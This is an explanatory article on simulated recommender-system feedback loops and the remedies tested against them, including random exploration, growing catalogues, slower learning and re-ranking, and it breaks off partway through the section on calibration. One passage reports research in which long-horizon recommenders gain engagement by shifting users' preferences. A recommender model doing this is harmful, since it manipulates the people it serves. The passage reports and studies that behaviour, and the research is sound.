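# Interventions tested in simulation to break recommender feedback loops

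## What the feedback loop is and how it is simulated

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as films, products or posts, to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. It learns what to select from people's behaviour, mostly what they have clicked, watched, bought or rated. Much of that behaviour is a response to earlier recommendations, so the system learns partly from its own effects. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. To study it, they simulate users, run recommenders on them for many rounds, and test changes that might weaken the loop or make it less harmful.

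### One turn of the loop

Consider a film service and one subscriber who likes thrillers and documentaries equally. The service keeps a score for every film, an estimate of how much she would enjoy it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, pointed out that many apparently different designs compute this score in the same way, as a product of two lists of numbers:

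$$s_{ui} = \theta_u \cdot \beta_i$$

Here $\theta_u$ is a list of numbers describing user $u$, and $\beta_i$ is a list describing item $i$. Recommender designs differ in how they set these lists. A popularity recommender gives every user the same $\theta$ and sets $\beta_i$ to the number of times people have consumed item $i$. Matrix factorization, a standard form of collaborative filtering, infers both lists from patterns across all users' histories.

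The service sorts the films by score and shows her the top twenty. She picks one, partly for its subject and partly because it is near the top of the list. The service adds the pick to its data, refits $\theta$ and $\beta$, and selects the next twenty. Suppose her first list had fifteen thrillers and five documentaries because the service lacked data. She will probably watch more thrillers than documentaries, and the refitted model will score thrillers higher for her. Her log has no data on the documentaries that the service never showed her.

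### Biased records and changed tastes

In this example her tastes stayed where they were and the data misrepresented them. Something else could have happened too: after a month of thrillers she might have come to prefer thrillers. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the two cases separate names. An "ML model feedback loop" runs through the training data. The system's decisions determine which observations it ever collects, as when a lender learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent. An "individual feedback loop" runs through the person, as when a news recommender promotes one kind of story and the reader's opinions follow. (Their scheme has three more loops. One of them, the sampling loop, covers people who give up on a system that serves them badly, which matters in any simulation where users can quit.)

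Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. If the service corrects its log for the lopsided first list, it will estimate her present taste better, but a recommender with accurate estimates can still change that taste later. A rule that removes the recommender's reward for changing people's tastes may not improve its estimate of her interest in documentaries. The service can't tell from the log alone which problem it has, because the share of thrillers rises in both cases.

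Whether a recommender has an incentive to change users' tastes depends on what it maximises. A myopic recommender chooses whatever brings the best immediate response. A long-horizon recommender, usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a cumulative reward), maximises the total over many steps, and it can raise that total by making users easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a small world with this incentive. Users with certain preferences choose less erratically, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The long-horizon system earned an average engagement of 7.49 per user, compared with 5.71 for the myopic system. However, when judged by users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth −0.08 under the long-horizon system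 and 1.99 under the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to show the incentive, so the size of the gap is not an estimate for real platforms. The myopic recommender also pulled preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, so maximising the immediate response does not guarantee that a recommender will leave preferences unchanged.

### The parts of a simulator

A simulator replaces the users and the catalogue with a program. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes the basic structure. A recommender maps a user's history to a slate (the list on display), a user model picks an item from the slate, and the item joins the history. Repeating these steps produces a trajectory. Implementing this structure requires five components.

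The first is the catalogue, whose items may be invented vectors of attributes or films and products from a real dataset. The catalogue may stay fixed or grow during the run.

The choice model is the rule for how a user picks an item from the slate. Carroll and colleagues use a conditional logit, in which a user with preferences $u$ picks item $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta x^\top u}$, adjusted for how common the item is in the slate. The user nearly always picks the best match when $\beta$ is large and picks almost at random when it is near zero. In other choice models, the pick depends mainly or only on an item's position in the list.

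A simulation may include preference dynamics, a rule for how tastes respond to what people see or choose. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, reports that only some simulators include preference drift. Without such a rule, tastes are fixed and the simulation can reveal only the data problem. Carroll and colleagues simulate users who drift towards "convenient" preferences, weighing the engagement they expect from future slates against engagement under their current preferences.

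The next component is the recommender, usually a real algorithm, with a schedule for retraining it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) divides two simulated years into monthly epochs and varies the strength of the loop through the adoption rate $\eta$, the probability that an active user picks from the recommender's list of twenty instead of choosing independently. At $\eta = 0$, the lists have no influence.

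The last component of a simulation is its outcome measures. The open-source simulator *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) stores each user's actual preferences separately from the recommender's predictions of them, so that prediction errors and preference shifts can be measured. Researchers agree little on formulas, but most of the quantities they measure fall into four categories.

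| Measure | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | What the platform gains from a user: clicks, summed item value, length of stay | A user who clicks in 7 of 10 sessions contributes 7 clicks |
| Popularity bias | Recommending already popular items more than tastes warrant | Films on the lists average 900 ratings each, films in the users' own histories 600 |
| Homogenization | Growing likeness of what different users see or consume | Two users who have each watched 50 films come to share 25 of them, where similar pairs used to share 10 |
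| Distance from initial preferences | How far a user, or the record of a user, has moved since the start | A profile that was half drama and half comedy becomes one-tenth drama |

Two formulas appear repeatedly. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two users by dividing the number of items they share by the number that either has consumed. In the table's example, it rises from 10/90, or 0.11, to 25/75, or 0.33. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two mixes, here of genres, by summing $p_g \ln(p_g/q_g)$ over genres $g$, where $p$ is the old share and $q$ the new one. It is zero when the shares have not changed and about 0.51 for the drama-and-comedy profile.

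### Why researchers use artificial users

Researchers simulate the loop mainly because nobody can observe preferences directly. A log records only the slates users were shown and the choices they made, but a method that claims to estimate or protect what people want has to be checked against their true preferences. Carroll and colleagues give this as one of their two reasons for simulating. The other is that a stored dataset cannot show how users would react to a new recommender, and the loop consists of such reactions.

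Loop effects are also hard to isolate on a live platform because they build up over many rounds of retraining, while everything else changes too. Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, argue that studies of real platforms end up examining a snapshot, because the whole system evolves as one unit and leaves no clean comparison. A simulator can run the same users through two histories that differ only in the recommender. It also avoids testing a policy that might manipulate people on a large number of them. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) counts the absence of danger to participants among the method's advantages, but finds the studies too varied and too sparsely documented to compare easily.

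The common alternative to simulating the loop is to split a fixed dataset into training and test portions and score the recommender once. A remedy can pass this test and still fail after the model has been retrained several times. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites an earlier survey of work on popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies tested offline, without updating the model.

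### What the loop does when nobody intervenes

Concern about the loop predates the current simulations. According to *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), Fleder and Hosanagar's 2009 analytical model implied that recommenders may reduce the diversity of sales over time. Later work on remedies most often starts from the experiment by Chaney and colleagues.

They simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. The utility of an item to a user lies between 0 and 1, depends on how well the item's attributes match the user's preferences in 20 dimensions, and never changes. Users know most of it beforehand, 98 per cent on average. At each step every user takes the one new-to-her item with the largest value of

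$$f(\text{rank}) \times P_{ui}, \qquad f(n) = n^{-0.8},$$

where $P_{ui}$ is the part of the utility that she knows. The exponent gives position a good deal of force: an item in tenth place must promise about 6.3 times the utility of the item in first place to win.

Chaney and colleagues simulated six recommenders: popularity, matrix factorization, content filtering (which matches item attributes to a user profile), social filtering (which relies on what a user's contacts consume), a random one, and an "ideal" one that ranks by true utility. They isolated the feedback loop by comparing two training regimes. In the first, each algorithm trained once, after 50 steps of randomly ordered new items, and then ran for 50 more. In the second, it trained at every one of 90 steps after a ten-step start-up. (The paper also mentions 1,000 time intervals, which fits neither regime; 1,000 items in total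 would fit.)

To measure homogenization, the simulation study paired each user with the user the recommender represented as most similar, then compared the pair's Jaccard index with the same pair's index under ideal recommendations. When the recommender was trained only once, similarity rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it kept rising under every recommender except the random one, without a matching rise in utility. Random pairs of users also became more similar. Excluding the random recommender, this increase was largest under the popularity recommender and smallest under content filtering. Since users' tastes are fixed in this simulator, the added similarity must come from what users saw and from how the models retrained on it.

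The evidence about lost utility is weaker. Users who did worse relative to the ideal platform tended to be those who had grown most like their nearest neighbour. This fits Chaney and colleagues' explanation that a model with few dimensions serves unusual tastes badly and pushes users who have them towards the majority, but it is only a correlation across users. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, yet matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items, so measuring homogenization alone can miss differences between recommenders. Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in T-RECS from the published description, running 400 trials for each recommender in each regime instead of the original ten. They found the same broad pattern of mild homogenization after one training and much more with repeated training.

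Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started their simulation from real ratings in the MovieLens 1M dataset, in which 6,040 people gave 1,000,209 ratings to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on 80 per cent of the data, produced a list for every user and simulated each user's choice from it, with the probability of choosing a film falling exponentially with its rank. They then invented a plausible rating for the chosen film and added it to the user's profile. They tried three algorithms: one that recommends the most popular unseen films, one that looks for users with similar ratings, and Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), a factorization method.

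They also gave a short argument for why popularity bias should compound. Let $\bar P_t$ be the average popularity of items in the data at round $t$, $|D_t|$ the number of ratings, $K$ the number of new interactions, and $\theta_t$ the margin by which recommended items exceed the data in popularity. Then

$$\bar P_{t+1} \approx \bar P_t + \frac{K\,\theta_t}{|D_t| + K}.$$

If 10,000 new interactions are added to a million ratings, and their average exceeds the existing one by a margin of 300, the overall average rises by about 3, and the next round starts from that higher figure. This argument assumes that the margin stays positive in every round, so the evidence that the average keeps rising has to come from the simulation runs.

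In the runs, the average popularity of recommended films rose under all three algorithms, fastest under BPR. The share of the catalogue that appeared on any user's list shrank, again most clearly under BPR, which had started with comparatively wide coverage. Users' genre mixes drifted from their starting point, and women's drifted further than men's. Men had supplied about three-quarters of the ratings, and over the rounds the women's profiles came to resemble those of the initial, mostly male population. Mansoury and colleagues say that these are changes in recorded profiles, not in anyone's intrinsic taste. Their choice model depends only on rank, so a simulated user cannot skip a highly ranked film because she dislikes the genre. Real users do skip such films, which would presumably slow the drift.

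Feedback loops can also affect individual and collective diversity in opposite ways. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) ran periodically retrained recommenders on Amazon shopping data. They found that individual users bought a more diverse range of products, while diversity across the whole population fell and demand became concentrated on a few popular items.

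### The families of intervention

Neither early study examined remedies in depth. Chaney and colleagues ran a preliminary test of reweighting the training data and reported that it could raise utility and reduce homogenization at the same time. Mansoury and colleagues conjectured that algorithms with less popularity bias in each round would also accumulate less of it. The later literature is still small. Out of 347 papers, Stoecker and colleagues found 24 that tested a remedy over repeated rounds, in simulation or on live users, and 17 of those changed how the model learns.

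Several kinds of intervention mainly target the data or the lists built from it. Random exploration shows users some items other than the predicted best, so the system collects data it would otherwise never have. Re-ranking reorders a finished list to add variety or to calibrate it, which means matching its mix of items to the mix in the user's history. Debiased training weights each recorded choice according to its propensity, the probability that the recommender would show that item to that user.

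Other remedies address how users respond over time. Limits on repeated exposure hold back the kinds of items a user has just seen a lot of, in case she gets bored and leaves. Some researchers redesign the training process or its objective so that the recommender has no incentive to change its users. Others keep the incentive but penalise preference shifts that depart from a safe shift, a trajectory the designer trusts as a baseline. Some add content from outside a user's predicted interests, in simulations where language models play the users.

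## Random exploration and a growing catalogue when interests reinforce themselves

Random exploration fills gaps in a recommender's data, but it may or may not help when the recommendations also change the user's tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, examined this in a small simulation where a user grows more interested in an item each time she clicks on it and less interested each time she sees it and doesn't click. They compared five recommenders, one of which shows items purely at random, and then repeated the comparison with a growing catalogue.

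### How an interest feeds on clicks

The simulated user has an interest $\mu_t(a)$ in each item $a$, a number that can be positive or negative. When the recommender shows her the item, she clicks with probability

$$\phi(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}},$$

a sigmoid curve. An interest of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance of a click, an interest of 1 gives 73 per cent, and an interest of 5 gives more than 99 per cent. Her interest then moves by a step that is specific to the item:

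$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases}\mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{after a click}\\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The user's interest in items that are not on display does not change. Jiang and colleagues drew the starting interests at random between −1 and 1, and each $\delta(a)$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Their standard run lasted 5,000 steps, with five of the 100 items on display at each step. They averaged the speeds over 30 runs.

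Averaging over the two outcomes gives the expected change in her interest from one display, $\delta(a)\,(2\phi(\mu)-1)$. For an item with $\delta = 0.01$, this is +0.0046 when her interest is 1 and −0.0046 when it is −1, so a mild liking or dislike tends to get stronger.

Jiang and colleagues measure the total change as $\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of squared changes across all items. They call the user's interests weakly degenerate if, for any finite bound, this distance eventually exceeds it, even if the distance later shrinks again. Interests are strongly degenerate if, for any finite bound, the distance eventually stays above it.

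They prove a theorem for each case, both about a single item that the recommender shows infinitely often. Weak degeneracy requires only that the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. The interest then has at least a minimum probability of escaping any fixed range within a certain number of steps, so with endless attempts it eventually escapes. The conditions for strong degeneracy are stricter. The steps must have a maximum size, and on average a high interest must rise, and a low one fall, by at least some fixed amount. Once the interest is far enough out, it then has a better than even chance of never returning, so it eventually leaves for good.

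Jiang and colleagues conclude from the second theorem that a user's interest in every item their simulated recommender keeps showing goes to plus or minus infinity. This can't be right for about half of the catalogue, where $\delta$ is negative. A click on such an item lowers the user's interest and a missed click raises it. With $\delta = -0.01$, the expected change is −0.0046 at an interest of 1 and +0.0046 at −1, so interest drifts back towards zero from both sides and the condition for strong degeneracy fails. The weak theorem still holds, but only because an extremely long streak of luck must happen eventually. In practice the interest stays around zero with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{|\delta|}$, which is at most 0.1. The simulation therefore contains reinforcing items, with positive $\delta$, and self-correcting items, with negative $\delta$, and interest diverges only for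 the reinforcing ones.

### Five ways to choose what to show

The Random recommender gives every item the same chance of being shown. The Oracle uses the user's true interests to show the five items that interest her most. The Optimal Oracle shows the five items with the largest $\delta$, regardless of her interests. None would make a usable product, but they show the range of possible outcomes.

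The other two recommenders are bandit algorithms, which learn from feedback which of several options pays best. As *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) explains, an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average reward and chooses the highest total. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, the score of an item is

$$\hat c(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left(1+t\ln^2 t\right)}{T(a)}},$$

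where $\hat c(a)$ is its click rate so far and $T(a)$ the number of times the user has seen it. Items she has never seen go first. Thompson sampling handles uncertainty by chance. For each item it draws a plausible click rate from a probability distribution, here a Beta distribution based on the item's clicks and missed clicks, and it shows the items with the highest draws.

For example, suppose that at step 1,000 item A has 90 clicks from 100 displays and item B has 3 clicks from 10. UCB scores A at 0.90 + 0.46 = 1.36 and B at 0.30 + 1.47 = 1.77, so it shows B again. Thompson sampling draws a rate near 0.89 for A and one around 0.33 for B, give or take 0.13, so it almost never shows B. Exploring less in this way tends to help in ordinary bandit problems, and *A Review of Causal Decision Making* notes that Thompson sampling usually forgoes less reward than UCB in the long run. When interests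 reinforce themselves, it makes the algorithm settle sooner on a few items and push them further.

In the fixed catalogue of 100 items, interests degenerated fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Every recommender except Random soon narrowed its display to five items. After 5,000 steps, the user's interests were still within about 3 of zero under Random, while the largest under the Oracle were more than ten times that.

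The long-run speeds can be worked out from formulas in the paper's appendix. If the recommender shows an item at every step and the user practically always clicks, her interest grows by $\delta$ per step. The five largest of 100 random draws between −0.01 and 0.01 are on average 0.0098, 0.0096, 0.0094, 0.0092 and 0.0090, so for five such items

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert_2}{t} \approx \sqrt{0.0098^2+0.0096^2+0.0094^2+0.0092^2+0.0090^2} \approx 0.021.$$

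Random display reaches each item only once in twenty steps. With about 50 reinforcing items whose squared $\delta$ averages $0.01^2/3$, the speed is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{50\times\frac{0.01^2}{3}} \approx 0.002.$$

(The appendix formula gives 0.0029, but it sums over all 100 items and so counts the self-correcting ones as if they diverged too.) In the actual runs, random display would have been even slower, because 250 displays per item are too few for most interests to reach full speed.

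Random display slows degeneration about tenfold but does not stop it. Part of the tenfold gap comes from squaring the changes, which gives extra weight to a few large ones. Adding up the sizes of the changes instead gives 0.047 per step for the five fastest items and 0.0125 for random display, a ratio of just under four. Interests still move under random display, which matters because some later work treats random display as the baseline for safe preference change.

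Jiang and colleagues also varied the size of the fixed catalogue from 10 items to 10,000. A larger catalogue slowed degeneration under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling, which spread their displays over more items. It sped up degeneration under both Oracles because it contained more extreme items for them to find. Among the learning algorithms, UCB benefited most because it must show every item once before repeating any, which takes 2,000 of the 5,000 steps with 10,000 items. Jiang and colleagues describe a large catalogue as a temporary solution because degeneration under UCB would eventually speed up in a longer run.

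### Why noise can make the Oracle worse

Jiang and colleagues tested whether randomness makes the Oracle less harmful by adding a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each interest before ranking, with $\epsilon$ up to 10, over 20,000 steps. The noisy Oracle degenerated faster than the exact one, contrary to what one would expect. Among the noisy versions, more noise meant slower degeneration.

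This happens because the exact Oracle does not search for the items with the largest $\delta$. It begins with the items that start with the highest interest. The self-correcting ones among them sink towards zero and drop off the list. The reinforcing ones stay, whether their $\delta$ is 0.009 or 0.001, because no other item gets a chance to overtake them. If five typical reinforcing items end up on the list, the formula above gives a speed of about 0.013. Noise occasionally puts other items on display, so an item with modest initial interest but a large $\delta$ can climb to the top. This pushes the speed towards 0.021, the figure for the five fastest items. Heavy noise also brings these items to the top, but it keeps displaying others in their place.

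Noise of a fixed size also stops having an effect once the top five interests lead all the others by more than $2\epsilon$, because it can no longer change which five rank highest. Even at $\epsilon = 10$, a fast reinforcing item needs only around 2,000 clicked displays to build that lead over an item in which the user's interest stays constant. This kind of exploration can therefore work against its designer's aim, because it helps the recommender find the items that change the user most, which the recommender then exploits.

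### Adding new items

If interest in an item runs away only when the user keeps seeing it, the recommender can stop showing it after a while, but it then needs other items to show. At five displays per step, a run of 10,000 steps has 50,000 displays, so a limit of ten displays per item would require 5,000 items. A run twice as long would require twice as many. The paper uses this pigeonhole argument to show that, in the worst case, keeping every item below some maximum number of displays requires a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time.

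Jiang and colleagues simulated a catalogue of $100 + 5t^{\eta}$ items at step $t$, with $\eta$ set to 0, 0.5 or 1. By step 10,000, the catalogue has 600 items at $\eta = 0.5$ and 50,100 at $\eta = 1$. They ran each combination ten times and tracked the largest change in any one interest.

| Recommender | How it picks items | Speed with 100 fixed items | Behaviour in a growing catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
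| Optimal Oracle | Largest $\delta$ | Fastest | Degenerates at every growth rate |
| Oracle | Highest true interest | Second | Degenerates at every growth rate |
| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw of a plausible click rate | Third | Stops only at linear growth |
| UCB | Click rate plus a margin for uncertainty, new items first | Fourth | Nearly stops at square-root growth |
| Random | Equal chance for all | Slowest | Stops at square-root growth |

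The Oracle gains nothing from new items because they start with an interest of at most 1 and can't displace an old favourite whose interest has reached 30. Thompson sampling gives each unfamiliar item a random score between 0 and 1, so with thousands of them in the catalogue, a few always score close to 1 and get shown. When new items arrive slowly, presumably too few score that high, which would explain why Thompson sampling needs the catalogue to grow linearly.

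Under Random with square-root catalogue growth, a user's interest in a reinforcing item from the original catalogue keeps growing through step one million, though ever more slowly, so "stops" is too strong a word. The item gets about 130 random displays in the first 10,000 steps, compared with nearly 500 if the catalogue does not grow. By step one million it has had more than 1,800. In the conference version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, the plot's scale ends at 0.010, about the size of a single step, so the plot presumably shows the change in interest divided by the number of steps. That quotient can approach zero while the change itself grows without limit. At linear growth, the user's interest practically stops changing, because the same item gets only about 6 displays by step 10,000 and 11 by step one million.

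### Clicks given up for stability

The paper has no table of engagement, but it claims that the Optimal Oracle maximises both long-term clicks and the speed of degeneration. If so, safety and engagement conflict by construction, because any move away from the worst recommender for the user's interests is also a move away from the best one for clicks.

The claim about clicks does not hold in the paper's own model. The Optimal Oracle picks items by $\delta$ alone, and the starting interests are as likely to be negative as positive. On average, half of its five items start below zero, and constant display turns these mild dislikes into strong ones. Jiang and colleagues report that interests under this recommender went to both extremes. Since likes and dislikes are symmetric in the model, the Optimal Oracle averages 2.5 clicks per step, the same as random display. The ordinary Oracle ends up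 showing five items that the user almost always clicks, so it gets close to the maximum of 5 clicks per step.

Keeping interests stable still conflicts with getting as many clicks as the ordinary Oracle. No starting interest exceeds 1, so a recommender that left every interest unchanged could get at most 0.73 × 5, or about 3.7, clicks per step.

Growing the catalogue has a similar hidden drawback. Under linear growth, five new items arrive per step and UCB must show unseen items first, so in this experiment it never shows any item twice, and no interest can move by more than 0.01. The user also clicks on only half of what she sees, because the recommender never uses what it has learned about her.

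### Variations on the same user

*Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) extends the model. It draws every step size between 0 and 0.01, which leaves only reinforcing items, and adds two kinds of randomness to the user's interests. Random fluctuation slowed the loop but did not prevent it, even when the fluctuations were ten times as large as the furthest a starting interest could be from zero. Occasional loss of interest did limit the loop. If interest in an item has a small probability $q$ of restarting from a fresh random value at each step, its expected level stays below roughly $0.005/q$, which is about 5 for one restart in a thousand steps.

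This weakens the case that a growing catalogue is necessary, because a fixed one is enough for users who sometimes forget. But a ceiling of 5 still means a click probability above 99 per cent, so the restarts have to be much more frequent before the user's behaviour looks moderate.

In these simulations, interest in one item has no bearing on interest in another. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user by a direction $p$ in a space of attributes, so that one item can change her view of many. An item with attributes $q$ changes her preferences to

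$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. Pleasing her is then almost trivial: pick any item that she likes even slightly, show it forever, and her preferences converge to it.

Random content doesn't protect the user in this model either. Dean and Morgenstern cite an earlier proof by Hązła and colleagues that a population in which everyone sees the same randomly chosen content almost surely splits towards two opposite poles eventually. They propose a calculated mix instead. Every item pushes the user's preferences in some direction, and if the catalogue is rich enough, a recommender can choose the proportions so that the sideways pushes cancel out on average and her preferences stay nearly constant. This requires knowing her initial preferences, or learning them from her reactions while those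 reactions are already changing her. Random exploration doesn't require this knowledge, but it would produce the right proportions only by chance.

### Amplification in a factorization recommender

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a study from Harvard and Facebook, criticise Jiang and colleagues on two counts: their theory assumes that the user sees each item infinitely often without saying how the recommender chooses, and their items are independent. (The first criticism applies to the theorems. The simulations do specify how each recommender chooses.) In the Facebook model the recommender is a matrix factorization system, which scores item $x$ as $s_x = u^\top x$ from a user vector $u$ and an item vector $x$. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(s_x)$, where $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid as before,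 and shows it with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{e^{\beta s_x}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\beta s_{x'}}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how random the recommendations are. For two items with scores 1 and −1, the recommender shows the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 55 times as often at $\beta = 2$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, it shows only the top item.

The user's actual probability of liking an item differs from the prediction by a drift term:

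$$\pi(x) = \sigma(s_x) + \gamma\,\alpha_x\,r(s_x), \qquad r(z) \approx 2.33\,z\,e^{-z^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, and $\alpha_x$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift has the same sign as the score, peaks at a score of about 0.7, and fades for items on which she already has a firm opinion. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67 per cent chance of a like, but the true chance is 83 per cent. Because she likes such items more often than predicted, the system raises the score, and her drift is then relative to the higher score.

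Because the surprises always point the same way, the only equilibrium is $u = 0, where the user is indifferent to everything. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that from any other start, the length of $u$ increases at every step, provided that the items vary in all dimensions. They don't establish how fast it increases, but the growth must eventually become very slow, because the drift is almost zero at a score of 3.

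They simulated the process with 15-dimensional vectors, running it for 200 steps on 100,000 artificial items and for 750 steps on film and song ratings (MovieLens 10M and Yahoo). From each ratings set they used the 50 users with the most ratings. In all cases $u$ grew, and the chance of a positive reaction approached 100 per cent for liked items and zero for disliked ones. Recommendations concentrated on the items most similar to the user's initial vector.

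More randomness slowed this concentration, which was weakest at $\beta = 0.5$ and strongest at $\beta = 2$. With more random recommendations, the user's preferences $u$ grew more slowly on the rating data but faster on the artificial items. One plausible reason is that a nearly deterministic recommender shows mostly high-scoring items, on which the user already has a firm opinion, while a more random one shows many items in the middle range, where the drift is strongest.

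Results for $\beta$ also differ across other simulations. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates mere exposure, the tendency to like what one has seen often, and finds that a high $\beta$ increases engagement but also makes preferences more extreme. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024), where creators also adapt to their audience, a high $\beta$ reduces polarization. When $\beta$ is low, every creator reaches every user fairly regularly, and the whole system polarizes sooner. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) finds a threshold. In one of its examples, the user's preferences end at the same point wherever they began when the equivalent parameter is 0.7, but at 0.8 the end point depends on the start. Random recommendations prevent lock-in there, but they also remove any influence of the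 user's original tastes on where she ends up.

### Removing items and learning more slowly

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested two remedies on a simulated user with some interest in problematic content. In this simulation, 1 per cent of the items were problematic, and the user's initial vector matched them well.

The global remedy removes some of these items for everyone, cutting their share in stages from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. At every level, the probability of showing the user a problematic item kept rising over the run. This is unsurprising given the formula for $f$. Removing nine-tenths of the items divides their combined weight by ten, but at $\beta = 1$ a rise of 2.3 in their scores relative to the rest multiplies it by ten again. The user's positive reactions to ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones moved $u$ in a direction that raised the problematic items' scores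 too.

The personal remedy leaves the catalogue unchanged and makes the system update $u$ more slowly. The learning rates tested were a constant rate of 1, two rates that decline every 20 steps, as $1/(1+k)$ and $1/(1+\sqrt{k})$ after $k$ such periods, and a rate that is lower for attributes where the user's vector is already large. Slower updates kept the recommendations more diverse and the user's vector smaller.

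This result deserves some suspicion because the model treats the user's true preferences as a fixed function of the system's own scores. If the system stopped learning, her preferences would stop changing, however many problematic videos she went on watching. Freezing the scores would not protect a real user whose preferences respond to what she sees. The declining rates also mostly delay the same changes. Over 200 steps, they add up to about 59 and 80 steps of learning at the full rate, and the proof that $u$ always grows holds for any learning rate. Kalimeris and colleagues did not try slower learning on real users because changing the parameters of a production system was infeasible. In their trial at Facebook, they instead lowered the scores of borderline videos for people who had been seeing many of them.

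## Re-ranking for diversity and calibration over fifty rounds of retraining

Re-ranking changes the order of the results and leaves the model alone, as the Facebook trial did, but more systematically. The recommender scores its candidates as usual, and a second procedure then builds the final list by weighing those scores against some property of the whole list, such as its share of little-known items. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) tested two such procedures for about 50 rounds, retraining the recommender on the simulated users' choices in every round. xQuAD rewards a list for covering less popular items, and calibration penalises a list whose mix differs from the mix in the user's history.

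### How xQuAD builds a list

xQuAD began as a method for web search, where a vague query can have several meanings and a good page of results covers more than one. Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2019), in *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking*, adapted it to popularity bias. They split the catalogue into a short head, the popular items that together account for 80 per cent of all ratings, and a long tail, which holds the rest. The procedure then fills the list one place at a time, always adding the candidate $v$ with the highest value of

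$$(1-\lambda)\,P(v|u) + \lambda \sum_{c} P(c|u)\,P(v|c) \prod_{i \in S}\bigl(1 - P(i|c,S)\bigr).$$

The first term is the recommender's estimate of whether user $u$ will like the item. In the second, $c$ runs over the two groups, $P(c|u)$ is the group's share of the user's history, and $P(v|c)$ is 1 if the item belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The product depends on $S$, the list so far. In the "Binary" version, the product is 1 until the list contains an item from the group and 0 afterwards, so the procedure promotes one item from a missing group and fills the other places by score. In the "Smooth" version, the product shrinks gradually as the group's share of the list grows.

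Suppose that 30 per cent of a user's history is long-tail and that her list contains only popular films so far. The best remaining popular film has a score of 0.9 and the best long-tail film 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the popular film gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the long-tail film 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the popular film ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the values are 0.36 and 0.42, and the long-tail film ranks higher. The order switches at $\lambda = 0.5$, and it would switch at a lower $\lambda$ if the two scores were closer.

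### How calibration builds a list

Harald Steck introduced calibrated recommendation in 2018, using genres. Most later studies also use genres, but *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that any set of categories would work. Holzleitner and colleagues use popularity bins instead, so that someone who mostly watches obscure films is mostly recommended obscure films.

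Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares $p_g$ in the history and the shares $q_g$ in the list:

$$C_{KL} = \sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{\tilde q_g}, \qquad \tilde q_g = (1-\alpha)\,q_g + \alpha\,p_g.$$

Without the small correction $\alpha$, the divergence would be infinite whenever the list omits a category that appears in the history, as *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) explains. The usual value is 0.01, according to *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the method. The re-ranker looks for the list $L$ that maximises

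$$(1-w)\sum_{i\in L} s(u,i) \;-\; w\,C_{KL},$$

where $s(u,i)$ is the recommender's score for item $i$ and $w$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in xQuAD.

Take a history that is 70 per cent popular and 30 per cent long-tail. For a list of 30 popular items, $\tilde q$ is 0.997 for the popular bin and 0.003 for the other, so

$$C_{KL} = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.997} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.003} \approx -0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13.$$

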